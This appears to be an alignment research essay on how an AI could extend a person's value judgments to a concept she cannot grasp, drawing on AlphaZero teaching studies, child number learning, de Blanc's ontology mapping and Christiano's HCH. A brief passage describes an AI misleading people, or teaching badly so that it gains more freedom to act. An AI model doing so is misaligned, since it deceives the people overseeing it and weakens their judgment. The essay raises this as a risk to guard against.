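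It is also unclear what the players learned. The researchers acknowledge that the lessons may have primed them to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general, although they think top players are less susceptible to this. A second group of grandmasters, studying AlphaZero positions chosen at random, would have helped settle this. The researchers ran that comparison only on the AI pupil. It learned a concept faster from examples of the concept than from random positions, but the examples also made it better at random positions, so part of its gain was general.

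For Nadia, the main limitation is the first filter. The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker AI had already learned from examples, so the study provides little evidence about the hardest cases. It also doesn't show that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond people, because many of the discarded candidates may have been familiar ideas or patterns that fit only a single position. The drop in scores on two concepts is weak evidence of a human limit, since one or two unlucky puzzles could explain it. The players had a fixed amount of time, and the researchers suggest that the players might have learned more if they could have tried their own moves and seen AlphaZero's replies.

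An AI could copy the design by showing Nadia some plans that have Z and some that don't, then asking her which plans in a new set have it. The AI knows the right answer, and the question doesn't assume anything about whether Z is unkind. The AI would have to choose the new plans carefully, because if most plans with Z happened to be long, she could score well by picking the long ones.

### How children learn what "five" means

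The grandmasters could build on the chess they already knew. Carey thinks children learning to count face a harder task, because they cannot yet express the concepts they are about to learn.

Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the Origin of Concepts*, describes the stages by which children learn what number words mean. Young two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three" while touching objects one by one. A child at this stage hands over one penny when asked for one, but grabs a bunch when asked for two or five. Carey calls her a "one-knower". Six to nine months later she learns what "two" means, and some months after that, "three". She then figures out how counting works, about a year and a half after she first learned the list. *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood* also puts full understanding at three or four years of age.

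Carelessness does not explain the early mistakes. When a child asked for four objects hands over the wrong number, the experimenter asks her to count them and fix the set. Children who understand counting add or remove objects as needed, but the others almost always add more, even when they have just counted to six. The results also agree across quite different tasks, so a child who is a one-knower on one test is a one-knower on the others.

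Carey argues that these children cannot express "seven" because it cannot be defined in any of the three ways they already have of representing quantity. The first is a rough sense of amount. Seven-month-olds can tell eight dots from sixteen but not eight from twelve, and a sense that rough cannot represent "exactly one more". The second keeps track of individual objects. Infants who see three objects go into a box will reach in for all three, but they lose track with four, and this system has no symbols for numbers. The third is grammar, which marks quantity with words such as "a" and "some" and, in a few languages, with special endings for two or three things.

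The child gets there by what Carey calls *bootstrapping*. She first learns the number words as a string of sounds, like "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". They are placeholders, and she knows only their order. After she has learned "one", "two" and "three" separately, she notices that the next word in the list always goes with a set with one more thing in it. She guesses that this continues, so that if a word stands for *n* things, the next word stands for *n* + 1. Now she knows what "seven" means, though nobody could have defined it for her a year earlier.

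If Carey is right, Nadia might still be able to learn Z even if the AI shows that no sentence in her vocabulary defines it.

Spelke (2011) doubts her account in *Quinian bootstrapping or Fodorian combination?* and considers other ways language and symbols could help children form number concepts. If children only combine concepts they already have, showing that no combination of Nadia's concepts amounts to Z would be strong evidence that she cannot be taught Z. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held, at least at one time, that every concept expressed by a single word is innate. On that view, experience can only bring out concepts a person already has, so Nadia either has Z innately or can never acquire it.

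*Core Knowledge Language and Number* (2017) objects to a common test that credits a child with number concepts only once she has mastered verbal counting. Children have to learn number words, so the test makes it true by definition that they have to learn number. An AI could make the same mistake with Nadia by testing whether she uses the label "Z" as it does, since she might be able to sort plans perfectly while describing them in her own way.

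Brain development between the ages of two and three may explain some of the change, but it cannot explain all of it. Children in China and Japan, whose languages do not mark plurals on nouns, become one-knowers several months later than American children. Carey also cites Peter Gordon's work with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has words for "one", "two" and "many" but no list for counting. Pirahã adults had no representation of large exact numbers, even though their brains were fully developed.

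Adults can also bootstrap new concepts. The astronomer Johannes Kepler coined the term *vis motrix* for whatever the sun was doing to move the planets, before he could say what it was. He developed the concept over years by comparing it with light and magnetism, and it became the precursor of Newton's gravity.

Ordinary teaching often fails even when a person could learn the concept. According to Carey, half of the college-bound students who take the SAT do not understand fractions and decimals, because they interpret what they hear in terms of whole numbers. She describes a science curriculum by Carol Smith for children who do not distinguish weight from density and who insist that a grain of rice weighs nothing. Teachers point out that fifty grains do weigh something, have the children weigh a fingerprint on a sensitive balance, and use boxes of dots to represent volume and weight. Telling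 these children that density is weight divided by volume would not have helped, because they did not yet have separate concepts of weight and density.

### Whether anything is beyond every human

Some people already have each of the concepts in these examples, except perhaps AlphaZero's. Philosophers disagree about whether there are concepts that no human could acquire.

Colin McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A rat's mind may be closed to a property that a monkey can grasp. In 1989 he argued that human minds are closed to the property of the brain that explains consciousness. His reason was that introspection makes us aware of consciousness but not of the brain, while perception makes us aware of the brain but not of consciousness. A theory based on what we perceive would only introduce more things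 of the same kind, so neither introspection nor perception can lead us to the property that links the brain to consciousness.

As Pérez points out, one of McGinn's main reasons is that he sees the mind as modular, with separate faculties doing separate jobs. The children Carey studied seem to get past such boundaries when they match a list of words to a sense of how sets grow. McGinn would have to show that no such process could reach the missing property. The children's success doesn't refute him, since the boundaries may be easier to cross for number than for consciousness.

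In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) make a different objection. They argue that McGinn shows at most that people could not get a satisfying grasp of the right theory, and that people might still be able to state it. Quantum mechanics is arguably like this, since physicists calculate with it successfully and still argue about what it means. The objection may defend human science against McGinn's argument, but it doesn't help Nadia much. If she needs to see what is wrong with deception before she takes back the word "kind", she could write down a correct theory of Z and still have no verdict on it.

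In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues by analogy that some things may be beyond human understanding. Some people never develop intellectually beyond the level of a nine-year-old and cannot understand general relativity. If everyone were like that, relativity would still be true, and anyone who suspected that the world contained things none of them could ever understand would be right. Perhaps other beings could understand things that we cannot, just as we can understand things that those people cannot. The encyclopedia article *Cognitive closure (philosophy)* attributes a similar thought to Noam Chomsky, that a species with a different cognitive structure might find some of our hard problems trivial. These arguments make it reasonable to take the possibility seriously, but they do not show that there is a further step above ours, since the last threshold might be one that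 most people have already crossed.

Donald Davidson doubted that the possibility makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he argued that we can recognize something as a language only by interpreting it, which means finding its speakers largely right about things we also have beliefs about. If we could translate nothing a creature said, we would have no reason to think it was speaking. That argument doesn't apply to the AI, which talks to Nadia about villages and promises in her own language and can't translate only Z. Davidson thought that partial failures of translation are also less clear than they seem, because we can always ask whether the speakers have a different concept or merely different beliefs. This is a fair challenge to an AI that announces a new concept, but the AI could respond by using Z to make predictions that nobody can make without it. That would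 be evidence that it had found something, whether or not anyone could translate the word. Nagel made the more basic objection that what exists does not depend on what we could recognize.

The physicist David Deutsch takes the most optimistic view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls human beings "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be understood. Part of his case comes from computing. One general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. He argues that human beings are universal in the same way, so an AI could be ahead of us only in speed and memory, and technology can give us more of both.

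This depends heavily on what "can" means. Suppose the AI needs a thousand trillion arithmetic operations to recognize Z in a plan. Nadia could do them by hand, at one a second, in about 32 million years. She would then have the answer "yes, this plan has Z" but might have no idea what Z was. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and produces good answers without understanding Chinese. Critics reply that the man, the rules and the paper together understand Chinese. Even if they are right, the system of Nadia and her paper is not Nadia, and her frozen disposition is not a record of how that system would respond.

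Deutsch's argument is about understanding, so he could say that Nadia should learn the explanation behind the program and skip the arithmetic. But that explanation still has to fit in her head. There are 2ᴺ ways to sort *N* plans into those with some property and those without it, and a memory of *B* bits can represent at most 2ᴮ of them. Whenever *N* is larger than *B*, at least half of the sortings don't fit. Most of these are arbitrary lists that nobody would want to learn, so this does not prove that anything important is beyond human beings. But Deutsch still needs either extra memory or a guarantee that every important concept is short enough to fit.

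Giving Nadia more memory inside her head would count as enhancement, but giving her more time or a notebook would not. Deutsch and McGinn could therefore agree that she cannot grasp Z as she is. They would still disagree about whether she would need only more memory and speed or an ability that no human has.

### What to try, and what failure shows

The AI can start teaching before anyone settles that dispute. The methods below run roughly from quickest to slowest. They come from the studies above, but nobody has tried the whole sequence.

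| What the AI tries | What it shows if this fails |
|---|---|
| Describe the effects of Z that Nadia can understand | Those effects do not settle her verdict, so Z may matter in itself |
| Define Z in words she knows | Z is not a simple combination of her present concepts, but "seven" isn't one for a two-year-old |
| Show her plans with and without Z, then test her on new ones | These examples did not teach her in the time she had |
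| Teach her the concepts that Z builds on, using placeholders and analogies | A step may be missing, or the AI may be wrong about what Z builds on |
| Split Z into parts, teach each part, then ask her to combine them | If she knows the parts, the trouble is in holding them together |
| Give her as much time and as many notes and diagrams as she wants | Lack of time or paper is probably not the obstacle |

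The AI also needs to test its own teaching. It could use the same methods to teach Nadia something unfamiliar that other people have learned and that seems about as complicated as Z, such as a topic from graduate mathematics. If she fails to learn that too, her failure with Z is little evidence that Z is beyond her. The AI could also try teaching Z to other people. If even one of them learns it, Z is within human reach, though it may still be beyond Nadia. When the AI teaches a modeled person, it can return her to her starting state and try a different lesson without interference from the last one, which a human teacher can't do.

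However many lessons fail, they do not prove that Z is beyond her, because that would require every possible course of teaching to fail. A single success would prove that she could learn it. A vocabulary of ten thousand words allows 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand words. Most are gibberish, but the AI could not try even all the sensible ones, and some lessons last for years.

Failed attempts to teach a concept can still be evidence that it is beyond the person. Suppose the AI begins by thinking it equally likely that Nadia can and can't learn Z, and that if she can, each teaching method has a 30% chance of working. If five methods fail, the probability that she can't learn Z rises to about 86%. This assumes that the methods fail independently. If all five relied on written explanations, and written explanations were the problem, the five failures would be little more evidence than one, and a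 single failure raises the probability to only about 59%.

Carey similarly warns that success at a task is evidence that an infant has an ability, but failure may only mean that she lacks another ability the task requires. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* describes this problem with Alex, a parrot who learned number words very slowly. Alex had to learn to pronounce each new word, so his slowness might have come from difficulty making the sounds rather than trouble with numbers.

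Proving that Z is beyond Nadia would require knowing how her mind works. Such proofs exist for simple machines. A device with a hundred internal states and nothing to write on cannot check whether a row of *a*s, however long, is followed by the same number of *b*s. There are 101 rows of zero to a hundred *a*s, so at least two of them must leave the device in the same state. It cannot then tell those two apart, and no training will change that. An AI with a complete readout of Nadia's brain might hope to prove something similar about her, but it would first need an exact account of what it is for a brain to grasp a concept, which nobody has.

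Until then, the judgment that Z is beyond Nadia depends on trusting whoever tried to teach it to her. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* warns that an AI could easily mislead people when it explains itself in concepts they don't share. If the AI gets more freedom to act whenever Nadia cannot judge, it has a reason to teach her badly. It would be safer to leave the teaching to a separate system that benefits only if she learns.

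## Extending the disposition without changing the person

Suppose the lessons have failed, and the AI has good reason to think that Nadia cannot understand Z. Before changing her abilities, it can look for an extension of her disposition. All eight complete rules that fit her record qualify, so the difficulty is finding a reason to use one rather than another.

The AI could translate its model of the world into Nadia's, tell her about Z's effects, build a verdict from small steps she can take, or extrapolate from her known judgments. Researchers developed these methods mostly for other problems, so what follows about Nadia is an inference from their work.

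### Translating the AI's model into hers

De Blanc's remedy for an ontological crisis is an algorithm that maps each state of an agent's new model onto states of its old one. The agent can then value a new state by looking up the corresponding old states.

Each of his models has a finite number of states, which the agent cannot observe directly. After the agent takes action *x*, the world moves to another state with probabilities given by a matrix $T^x$. The agent then receives a signal, and a matrix *A* gives the probability of each signal in each state. Both models use the same actions and signals, because these depend on the agent's body.

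The map φ takes a state of the new model and returns probabilities over the old states. If *U* is the old utility function, the new one is *U*∘φ, the average of the old utilities weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever names the states have, and to come as close as possible to a perfect one-to-one match. He therefore adds a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹ (which need not be an exact inverse), and chooses the pair so that each model can stand in for the other. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, make the prediction there, and translate the result back with little loss. The algorithm minimizes

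$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1})$$

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that really follow another. (The terms with *A* follow de Blanc's description in words, since his formula as printed multiplies matrices whose sizes do not match.)

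In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. De Blanc searched for the best maps by hill climbing, which starts from random numbers and keeps any small change that improves the score. The search settled on several different solutions, and this was the best of ten runs:

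| Place in the five-place corridor | Matching place in the four-place corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right end gets a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, so the agent still heads for the right end. De Blanc finds this intuitive, though he allows that one could, at a stretch, want the agent to stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

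The map works less well in the middle. An agent that moves right from place 3 arrives at place 4, but with de Blanc's numbers the translated prediction gives place 4 a probability of only 36% and the right end about 50%. The map also translates goals about the middle oddly. If the agent had wanted to stand at the second place in the old corridor, the map would give full value to place 2 of the new corridor and half value to place 3. That half value comes from the shape of the two corridors, not from anything the agent wants.

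In Nadia's case, her concepts are the old model and the AI's are the new one. Suppose she distinguishes honest plans, which she judges kind, from deceptive ones. The AI does too, but it also divides honest plans into those with Z and those without. If the two sorts of honest plan always look the same to Nadia, the algorithm maps both onto "honest" and returns "kind" for Z. It cannot leave Z unmapped, because the probabilities that φ gives for any state must add up to 1.

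The method can fail even with concepts that Nadia has. Suppose she objects to a deception even though nothing that she or the villagers could observe would ever reveal it. Her model then has separate states for "honest" and "secretly deceptive", with the same signals and the same pattern of transitions. A map that swaps them gets the same perfect score as one that doesn't, so the AI could translate an honest plan as a deceptive one. De Blanc deliberately made the names of the states irrelevant, which is sensible for corridors. But Nadia objects to deception because of what it is, not because of its role in predicting her observations.

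The AI could detect this failure if it repeated the search from many starting points and found maps that score equally well but give opposite verdicts. It could also detect some losses by translating into Nadia's model and back. If the map back splits honest plans evenly, a plan with Z comes back as a plan with Z only half the time, so the AI can tell that it has dropped a distinction. But the color of the paper would come back just as unreliably, so the AI can't tell from this whether the distinction would matter to her. Nor can the AI compare its result with common sense, as De Blanc could when his result concerned where to stand in a corridor, because nobody has common sense about Z.

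### Telling her what Z does

The AI could instead work out what Z changes among the things Nadia recognizes, ask her to judge those changes, and use the result as her verdict on Z. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a formula that makes the assumption behind this method easy to see. He splits the value of an outcome *o* into the value it has in itself, *r*(*o*), and the difference it makes to other outcomes:

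$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact of *o* on *x* is the expected value of *x*'s happening or not happening if *o* occurs, minus the same quantity if *o* does not occur. In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination only because it makes flu less likely. All of its value to her therefore comes from its impact, and it would be worth nothing to her if she were already immune.

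Suppose the AI finds that Z has two effects Nadia can understand. It raises the chance that old neighbors stay in touch from 40% to 60%, and she values their staying in touch at 10 points. It also raises the chance that someone loses their home from 2% to 5%, which she values at −50. The impacts are +2 and −1.5, so

$$V(Z) = r(Z) + 0.5$$

Z makes the plan slightly better if *r*(Z) is zero and worse if *r*(Z) is −1. The list of effects does not determine which value is right, and Nadia cannot tell without understanding Z.

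One could reply that *r*(Z) must be zero. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts and describes basic value as the result of a capacity to evaluate experiences as good or bad. If Nadia cannot respond to Z, perhaps Z has no basic value for her, and only its effects are left to evaluate. This is the best argument for the method, but it equates the blank for Z with indifference, like her indifference to the color of the paper.

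A child who does not yet understand promises shows why this matters. An adult describes a broken promise by its effects: a friend waits at a gate for twenty minutes, feels a little sad, and goes to play with someone else. The child says that this isn't very bad. The description is accurate and she has judged it fairly, but it omits most of what adults object to in a broken promise. A few years later she can correct her answer, which Nadia will never be able to do with Z.

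The AI can test how often the method misleads Nadia about properties she understands. It could describe a deceptive plan only by its effects, without letting her guess the deception, and compare her verdict with the one she gives when she knows. If she approves of the effects but condemns the plan, deception matters to her in itself. A hundred such trials with different properties might show that effects alone lead to the right verdict 95 times. That would be encouraging, but humans have concepts for all hundred properties, and it is hard to say whether Z is more or less likely than those properties to matter in itself.

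The AI also has to choose what to mention. Z may have thousands of effects, and some may be changes in Y or X, which Nadia cannot judge either. A simple check is to have one system argue for the plan and another argue against it, both using only true statements about effects. If she agrees with whichever system spoke last, the choice of effects is determining her verdict.

### Building the verdict from small steps

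Small steps would deal with the contract of ten thousand clauses, where the harm lay in a single pair of clauses. At five minutes a pair, Nadia would need about 475 years without sleep to check them all. Fifty million copies of her could each check one pair and be done in five minutes. She is already disposed to make each of the judgments involved.

Warren's account of addition, which Guardo (2021) explains in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, supports treating the result as hers. On this account, people answer very small sums directly. A person has no immediate answer to 1,091 + 2,906, but she has a *complex disposition* to work through the columns and arrive at 3,997. If the numbers are long enough, she would die of old age before finishing, so she has no complex disposition to answer. But for each column, she is still disposed to add the two digits and whatever she has carried,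 and to write down the result. Warren holds that this gives her a *composite disposition* to answer the whole sum, because her dispositions for the single columns would produce that answer if someone linked them together.

How the steps are linked matters as much as the steps themselves. To add 68 and 57, Nadia adds 8 and 7, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1 to get 125. Someone who adds each pair of digits as she would but doesn't carry the 1 gets 115. Her work on shorter sums shows how she links the columns, but she has never linked steps into a verdict on Z, so there is no such record to follow.

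Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) leaves the linking to the person. In it, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. (HCH is a recursive acronym for the title.) Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, and said that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can run an endless tree of people, but a program could approximate it by predicting what a person would say after consulting that same program.

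In the comments on the post, Richard Kennaway asked how the process ever ends, since if Hugh always asks the machine, every copy waits for the next. Vaniver replied that Hugh should answer the questions he can and split up the ones he can't. If he can't prove a conjecture but could with three smaller results, he asks a copy to prove each one. Those copies split their tasks again, until they reach pieces that are easy to prove. Kennaway objected that this only produces the answer Hugh would have reached alone, but faster. That would be ideal for an AI consulting Nadia, because its task is to find the answer she would have reached alone.

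Christiano guessed that a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions, might be able to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it, the commenter who had asked him, pointed out that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree contains over 1.1 billion days of work, or about three million years, but nobody in it has more than a day. If a concept takes Nadia two years to learn, there may therefore be no copy of her in the tree who can learn it.

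A tree can nevertheless get results that depend on ideas none of its members has. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* retells a story about Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for sudden flashes of insight. He was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*, where *n* is between 50 and 500. The task was to find the house for which the numbers to its left and the numbers to its right have the same total. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved every puzzle of this type. People who know only simple arithmetic could divide the possible streets among themselves and find the one with 288 houses, where the house is number 204. None of them would need to think of a continued fraction, and anyone could check that the numbers on each side add up to 20,706.

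In the same way, the tree could divide the arithmetic for recognizing Z among the copies, but no copy would understand the result better than Nadia would if she did it all by hand. Some copy would still have to judge whether Z makes the plan unkind, and every copy's disposition has the same gap as Nadia's.

If each copy passes that question on and repeats whatever answer comes back, "kind" and "not kind" are both possible results for Z, because either one can be repeated at every level. Nothing about Nadia rules out either answer. cousin_it raised the general problem that HCH is a *fixed point*, an answer that the process returns when given that same answer, and that there may be many of these. One might even brainwash whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that unless the chains of questions end, specifying the person does not fix a unique result, and that ruling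 out bad results would take further work.

Even if the copies in the tree could reach a verdict on Z by judging only its parts, they may need instructions about what to look for, and if the AI supplies those instructions, the verdict depends on the AI. Suppose the ten thousand clauses together cause some harm only if an odd number of them are of a certain type. The copies can easily count those clauses and pass the totals upward, but they will do so only if somebody tells them to, and the person at the top will object only if somebody tells her that an odd total is bad.

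Yudkowsky makes a similar objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. The copies in a system like this might jointly carry out Hessian-free optimization, an advanced technique for training neural networks, without any of them understanding it. None of them could then tell whether the system was using it for good or evil, so well-meaning parts do not always make a well-meaning system. Yudkowsky thought the proposal had to rest on some narrower assumption, but he did not know which one Christiano wanted to use.

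Christiano writes in his post that more guarded people would make the system less capable but more likely to reflect their interests, and he leaves open whether a prudent person could achieve both. With Z, a copy who refuses to pass on anything she doesn't understand will report that she cannot answer, and so will the copies above her. The tree then returns no verdict, which correctly reports Nadia's disposition but gives the AI no new information.

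Small steps can also add up to a bad verdict even when every copy understands what she is doing. Suppose the plan includes a bus back to the old cemetery, and the AI asks each copy to compare two versions of the plan whose fares differ by one cent. Each says that the more expensive version is just as kind as the cheaper one. After five thousand comparisons, the fare has gone up by $50 and the verdict is still "kind". Nadia would object if she saw the first and last versions together. We can use her direct judgment to find the mistake here, but no direct judgment is available for Z.

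To rule out ordinary errors, Warren counts only dispositions that are *general* and *stable* in *normal* conditions, so a person must give the same answer in the overwhelming majority of situations, keep giving it when she checks, and not be drunk or exhausted. The AI would need a similar defense. If each copy slips once in a thousand steps and a verdict depends on ten thousand correct steps, the chance of a run without errors is about 1 in 22,000. Checking would remove most random slips, but it would not help with the bus fares, where every copy would give the same answer however often she checked.

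Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, argues that Warren's conditions fail even for addition. Suppose someone adds on most attempts but gives the quaddition answer on every prime-numbered attempt. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so the share of quaddition answers shrinks toward zero and she passes the test for stability. Guardo objects more generally that even if the dispositions Warren selects match addition, Warren has not explained why they should determine what is correct, rather than the dispositions the same person has when she is tired. Replying that they give the right answers would be circular.

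Guardo argues that other theories meet this demand. For example, neuroscientists who locate general knowledge in the neocortex can cite brain scans and patients with brain injuries to explain why that tissue is the relevant part. Guardo is answering the objection that the demand is unfair because any theory that explains one thing by another has to start somewhere.

Similarly, someone could ask why one way of splitting a question should count and not another. For most questions, a good answer under HCH is that Nadia chose that split. Her choice carries weight when she understands what she is splitting, but she knows Z only as a letter, so her choice of how to split a question about it wouldn't carry that weight.

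To check whether a tree's verdict is Nadia's, the AI could first use the tree on plans that she can judge herself in a week and compare its verdicts with hers. It could then have the tree split the question about Z in several ways. If the verdict depends on the split, the links produced it. The AI could also trace an unexpected verdict down to the copy where it first appeared. The case for calling the verdict Nadia's is good if that copy can explain in her own terms what changed her mind, and poor if nobody in the tree can explain it, even if every copy did her job perfectly.

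### Continuing the pattern in her judgments

The AI might also pick whichever of the eight rules continues Nadia's known judgments most naturally. Lewis defended this kind of answer to Kripke in 1983. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted the naive reply that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get big, while someone who quadds does something different. This reply requires some properties to be objectively more *natural* than others. Having unit charge and being spherical are perfectly natural. Adding is less natural, but quadding is worse "by a disjunction", since its definition needs an extra "or". If a person's usage fits both, she means the more natural one. Likewise, "green" means green, not "green until a certain date and blue after that".

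Boghossian saw no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both natural properties, which explain similarity and appear in scientific laws, and natural functions such as addition. An AI that ranks Nadia's eight rules would need a notion that also covers kindness.

It could use a more practical measure and prefer the rule with the shortest definition. But the length of a definition depends on the concepts available for writing it. Suppose Nadia's record shows that deceiving people and taking away their carers both count against a plan. She has a separate concept for each. The AI, which forms concepts for its own predictive purposes, has a single concept, Q, that covers both of these and also covers Z. Two rules that fit everything in her record then compare as follows:

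| What counts against a plan | Concepts needed, using Nadia's plus Z | Concepts needed, using the AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and loss of carers, but not Z | 2 | 2 (Q, except Z) |
| Deception, loss of carers and Z | 3 | 1 (Q) |

The simpler rule ignores Z if the rules are written with Nadia's concepts, but counts Z against the plan if they are written with the AI's. If the AI treats each extra concept as making a rule a thousand times less likely, and considers only these two rules, it will be 99.9% sure that Z is harmless in the first case and equally sure that it isn't in the second. Recording more of Nadia's judgments would not change either figure, because the AI's conclusion about Z comes from the measure of naturalness and not from her.

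Using Nadia's concepts would penalize any rule that mentions Z relative to the same rule without it, because Z is not one of her concepts. The choice may seem respectful, since the values are hers, but it would tend to make everything beyond her capacity come out as irrelevant, however much it resembled the things she cares about. The encyclopedia reports a similar complaint about Lewis. People normally have authority about what they mean, and it is hard to see where that authority comes from if objective facts about naturalness settle what they mean. His view seems to leave no room for the speaker's own contribution, which is what the AI is looking for in Nadia's case.

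De Font-Reaulx has a better way to continue a pattern, which starts from what he calls the *value generalization problem*. People care about far more outcomes than they ever get to show an attitude toward, so even an AI that has learned every value a person could communicate has to predict the rest. The problem gets worse as AI becomes more capable. A system that only picks songs needs to know about songs, and statistics work well for that. Spotify, for example, can predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band from what other listeners like. But a powerful system can bring about things that have never happened before, and statistics don't help predict a person's attitudes toward those.

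De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer some values from others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin does not want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably wants to stay healthy and a scorpion would threaten that. The same reasoning applies to disasters nobody has imagined, if they would damage things people are known to value. He thinks researchers overlook this because they represent values as a utility function, which can show that Miriam values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second.

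This improves on counting concepts because the connections belong to the person, and Miriam can confirm why she wants the vaccine. But it extends only the impact part of the formula. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's value for an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it. A scorpion has a value for someone who has never thought about scorpions, because she would recognize the danger once she learned what it was. Nadia could encounter Z every day without recognizing it, so the definition gives no value to *r*(Z). An AI that wants a number for *r*(Z) has to assume one, for example by supposing that most things are worth nothing in themselves. That is a reasonable guess about the world in general, but it is another assumption about which sets of values are natural.

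De Blanc ended his paper with much the same problem. He suggested that designers might give an agent a single model of the world with utilities for only some of its states. He wanted the agent to generalize from those to the rest, but he did not say how.

An AI could compare measures of naturalness by hiding a hundred of Nadia's recorded judgments and seeing how many each measure predicts. If one gets 96 right and another gets 80, it should prefer the first for cases she understands. It can't test the measures this way on Z, because there is no hidden judgment to compare with the prediction. It would be a warning sign if two measures did equally well on the hidden judgments but made different predictions about Z.

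Nadia might choose the measure herself, since her disposition could include views about how her values should grow, and the AI could consult those too. Suppose she says that anything sufficiently like deception should count the way deception does. In a familiar case, such as an advertisement that contains no false statement but leaves people with a false belief, she can say which similarities matter to her. Z may be like deception in some respects and unlike it in others. She cannot compare these respects, so the AI would have to decide for her which ones matter.

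## Specifying an enhanced version of the person

The AI could give a model of Nadia the ability to understand Z and then ask the model about the plan, instead of extending Nadia's disposition for her. This would change only the model, not Nadia herself. But somebody would have to choose among the many ways to change the model.

Let *e* be a full description of an enhancement, and let $d_e$ be the modeled person's revision disposition after it. Nadia's own function *d* has no value for Z, but $d_e(\text{kind}, Z)$ may have one. The question of what "an enhanced Nadia" would say has no definite answer until someone specifies *e*. Similarly, Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the article's author would judge that world to be after "an idealized process of reflection", so the value depends on a process that the article leaves unspecified.

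### Why more knowledge and speed may not be enough

In the simplest examples of extrapolation, a person needs only a fact or more time to think. Fred needs to know which box holds the diamond. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, she would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, using only concepts she already had.

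Nadia can't know that the plan has Z without the concept of Z. Similarly, a dog can learn that its owner is at the door, but not that its owner is behind on the mortgage, because it has no concept of a mortgage. Writing the sentence into its brain would not give it the concept. The phrase "Nadia, if she knew that the plan has Z" therefore describes nobody until something gives her the concept. Arbital asks what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. That condition may therefore include an enhancement that the article does not describe, although the article acknowledges that terms like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem complicated and value-laden.

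Thinking faster gives a person more steps but no new abilities. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubted that a thousand years of living as a dog would produce any human insight. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first. A designer enhancing a person would have to specify the equivalent changes to the person's mind.

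People have learned more over time than dogs have. Nobody knew calculus ten thousand years ago, and human brains have not changed much since. So some concepts that seem beyond Nadia may only require very long study. Those concepts would be unfamiliar to her, whereas Z is beyond her capacity.

Yudkowsky anticipated part of this problem by declaring that "thought faster" would also cover thinking smarter, including straightforward changes that let a person's existing thought processes use more neurons or more computing power. This allows enhancement but doesn't settle which changes are straightforward. For example, adding a billion neurons doesn't improve a person's thinking until someone decides what to connect them to. Arbital's list of directions of extrapolation doesn't include new abilities, unless its phrase "all the arguments" covers arguments that use concepts no human has.

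### What a designer could change

The possible changes range roughly from shallow to deep. Nobody has enhanced a model of a person, so any account of the changes' side effects is partly guesswork.

Giving the person more time is the mildest change and does not yet count as enhancement. More time would be enough for Nadia to get through the long contract, but it could still change her. Someone who spent 475 years alone with a contract would have different habits afterward and might have developed a lasting dislike of contracts. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making decisions "alone in a padded cell", so his version also models how people influence one another.

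A larger long-term memory would let Nadia remember what she has read, so she could learn concepts that require more background than anyone can now retain. But forgetting is also useful. In *The Mind of a Mnemonist* (1968), the psychologist Alexander Luria described a man whose memory seemed to have no limit. He had trouble recognizing faces because they looked different to him with every change of expression, and the images that words called up could make him lose track of a passage's meaning. Those vivid images may have caused more of the trouble than his memory did. If Nadia forgot nothing, she might also find it harder to forgive people, which could affect what she counts as kind.

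Working memory is what a person can hold in mind at one moment, often about four unrelated items. If Z is a pattern in twelve features of a plan, Nadia could compare all 66 pairs of features on paper and still not see it, just as a student can check every line of a proof without seeing why the theorem is true. If she could hold all twelve features in mind, she might see the pattern at once. But some of her present judgments may depend on her limited working memory. Perhaps she starts by asking whether anyone is lying because that usually settles the matter. With more working memory, she might stop using this shortcut, and her verdicts on plans she already understood could change too.

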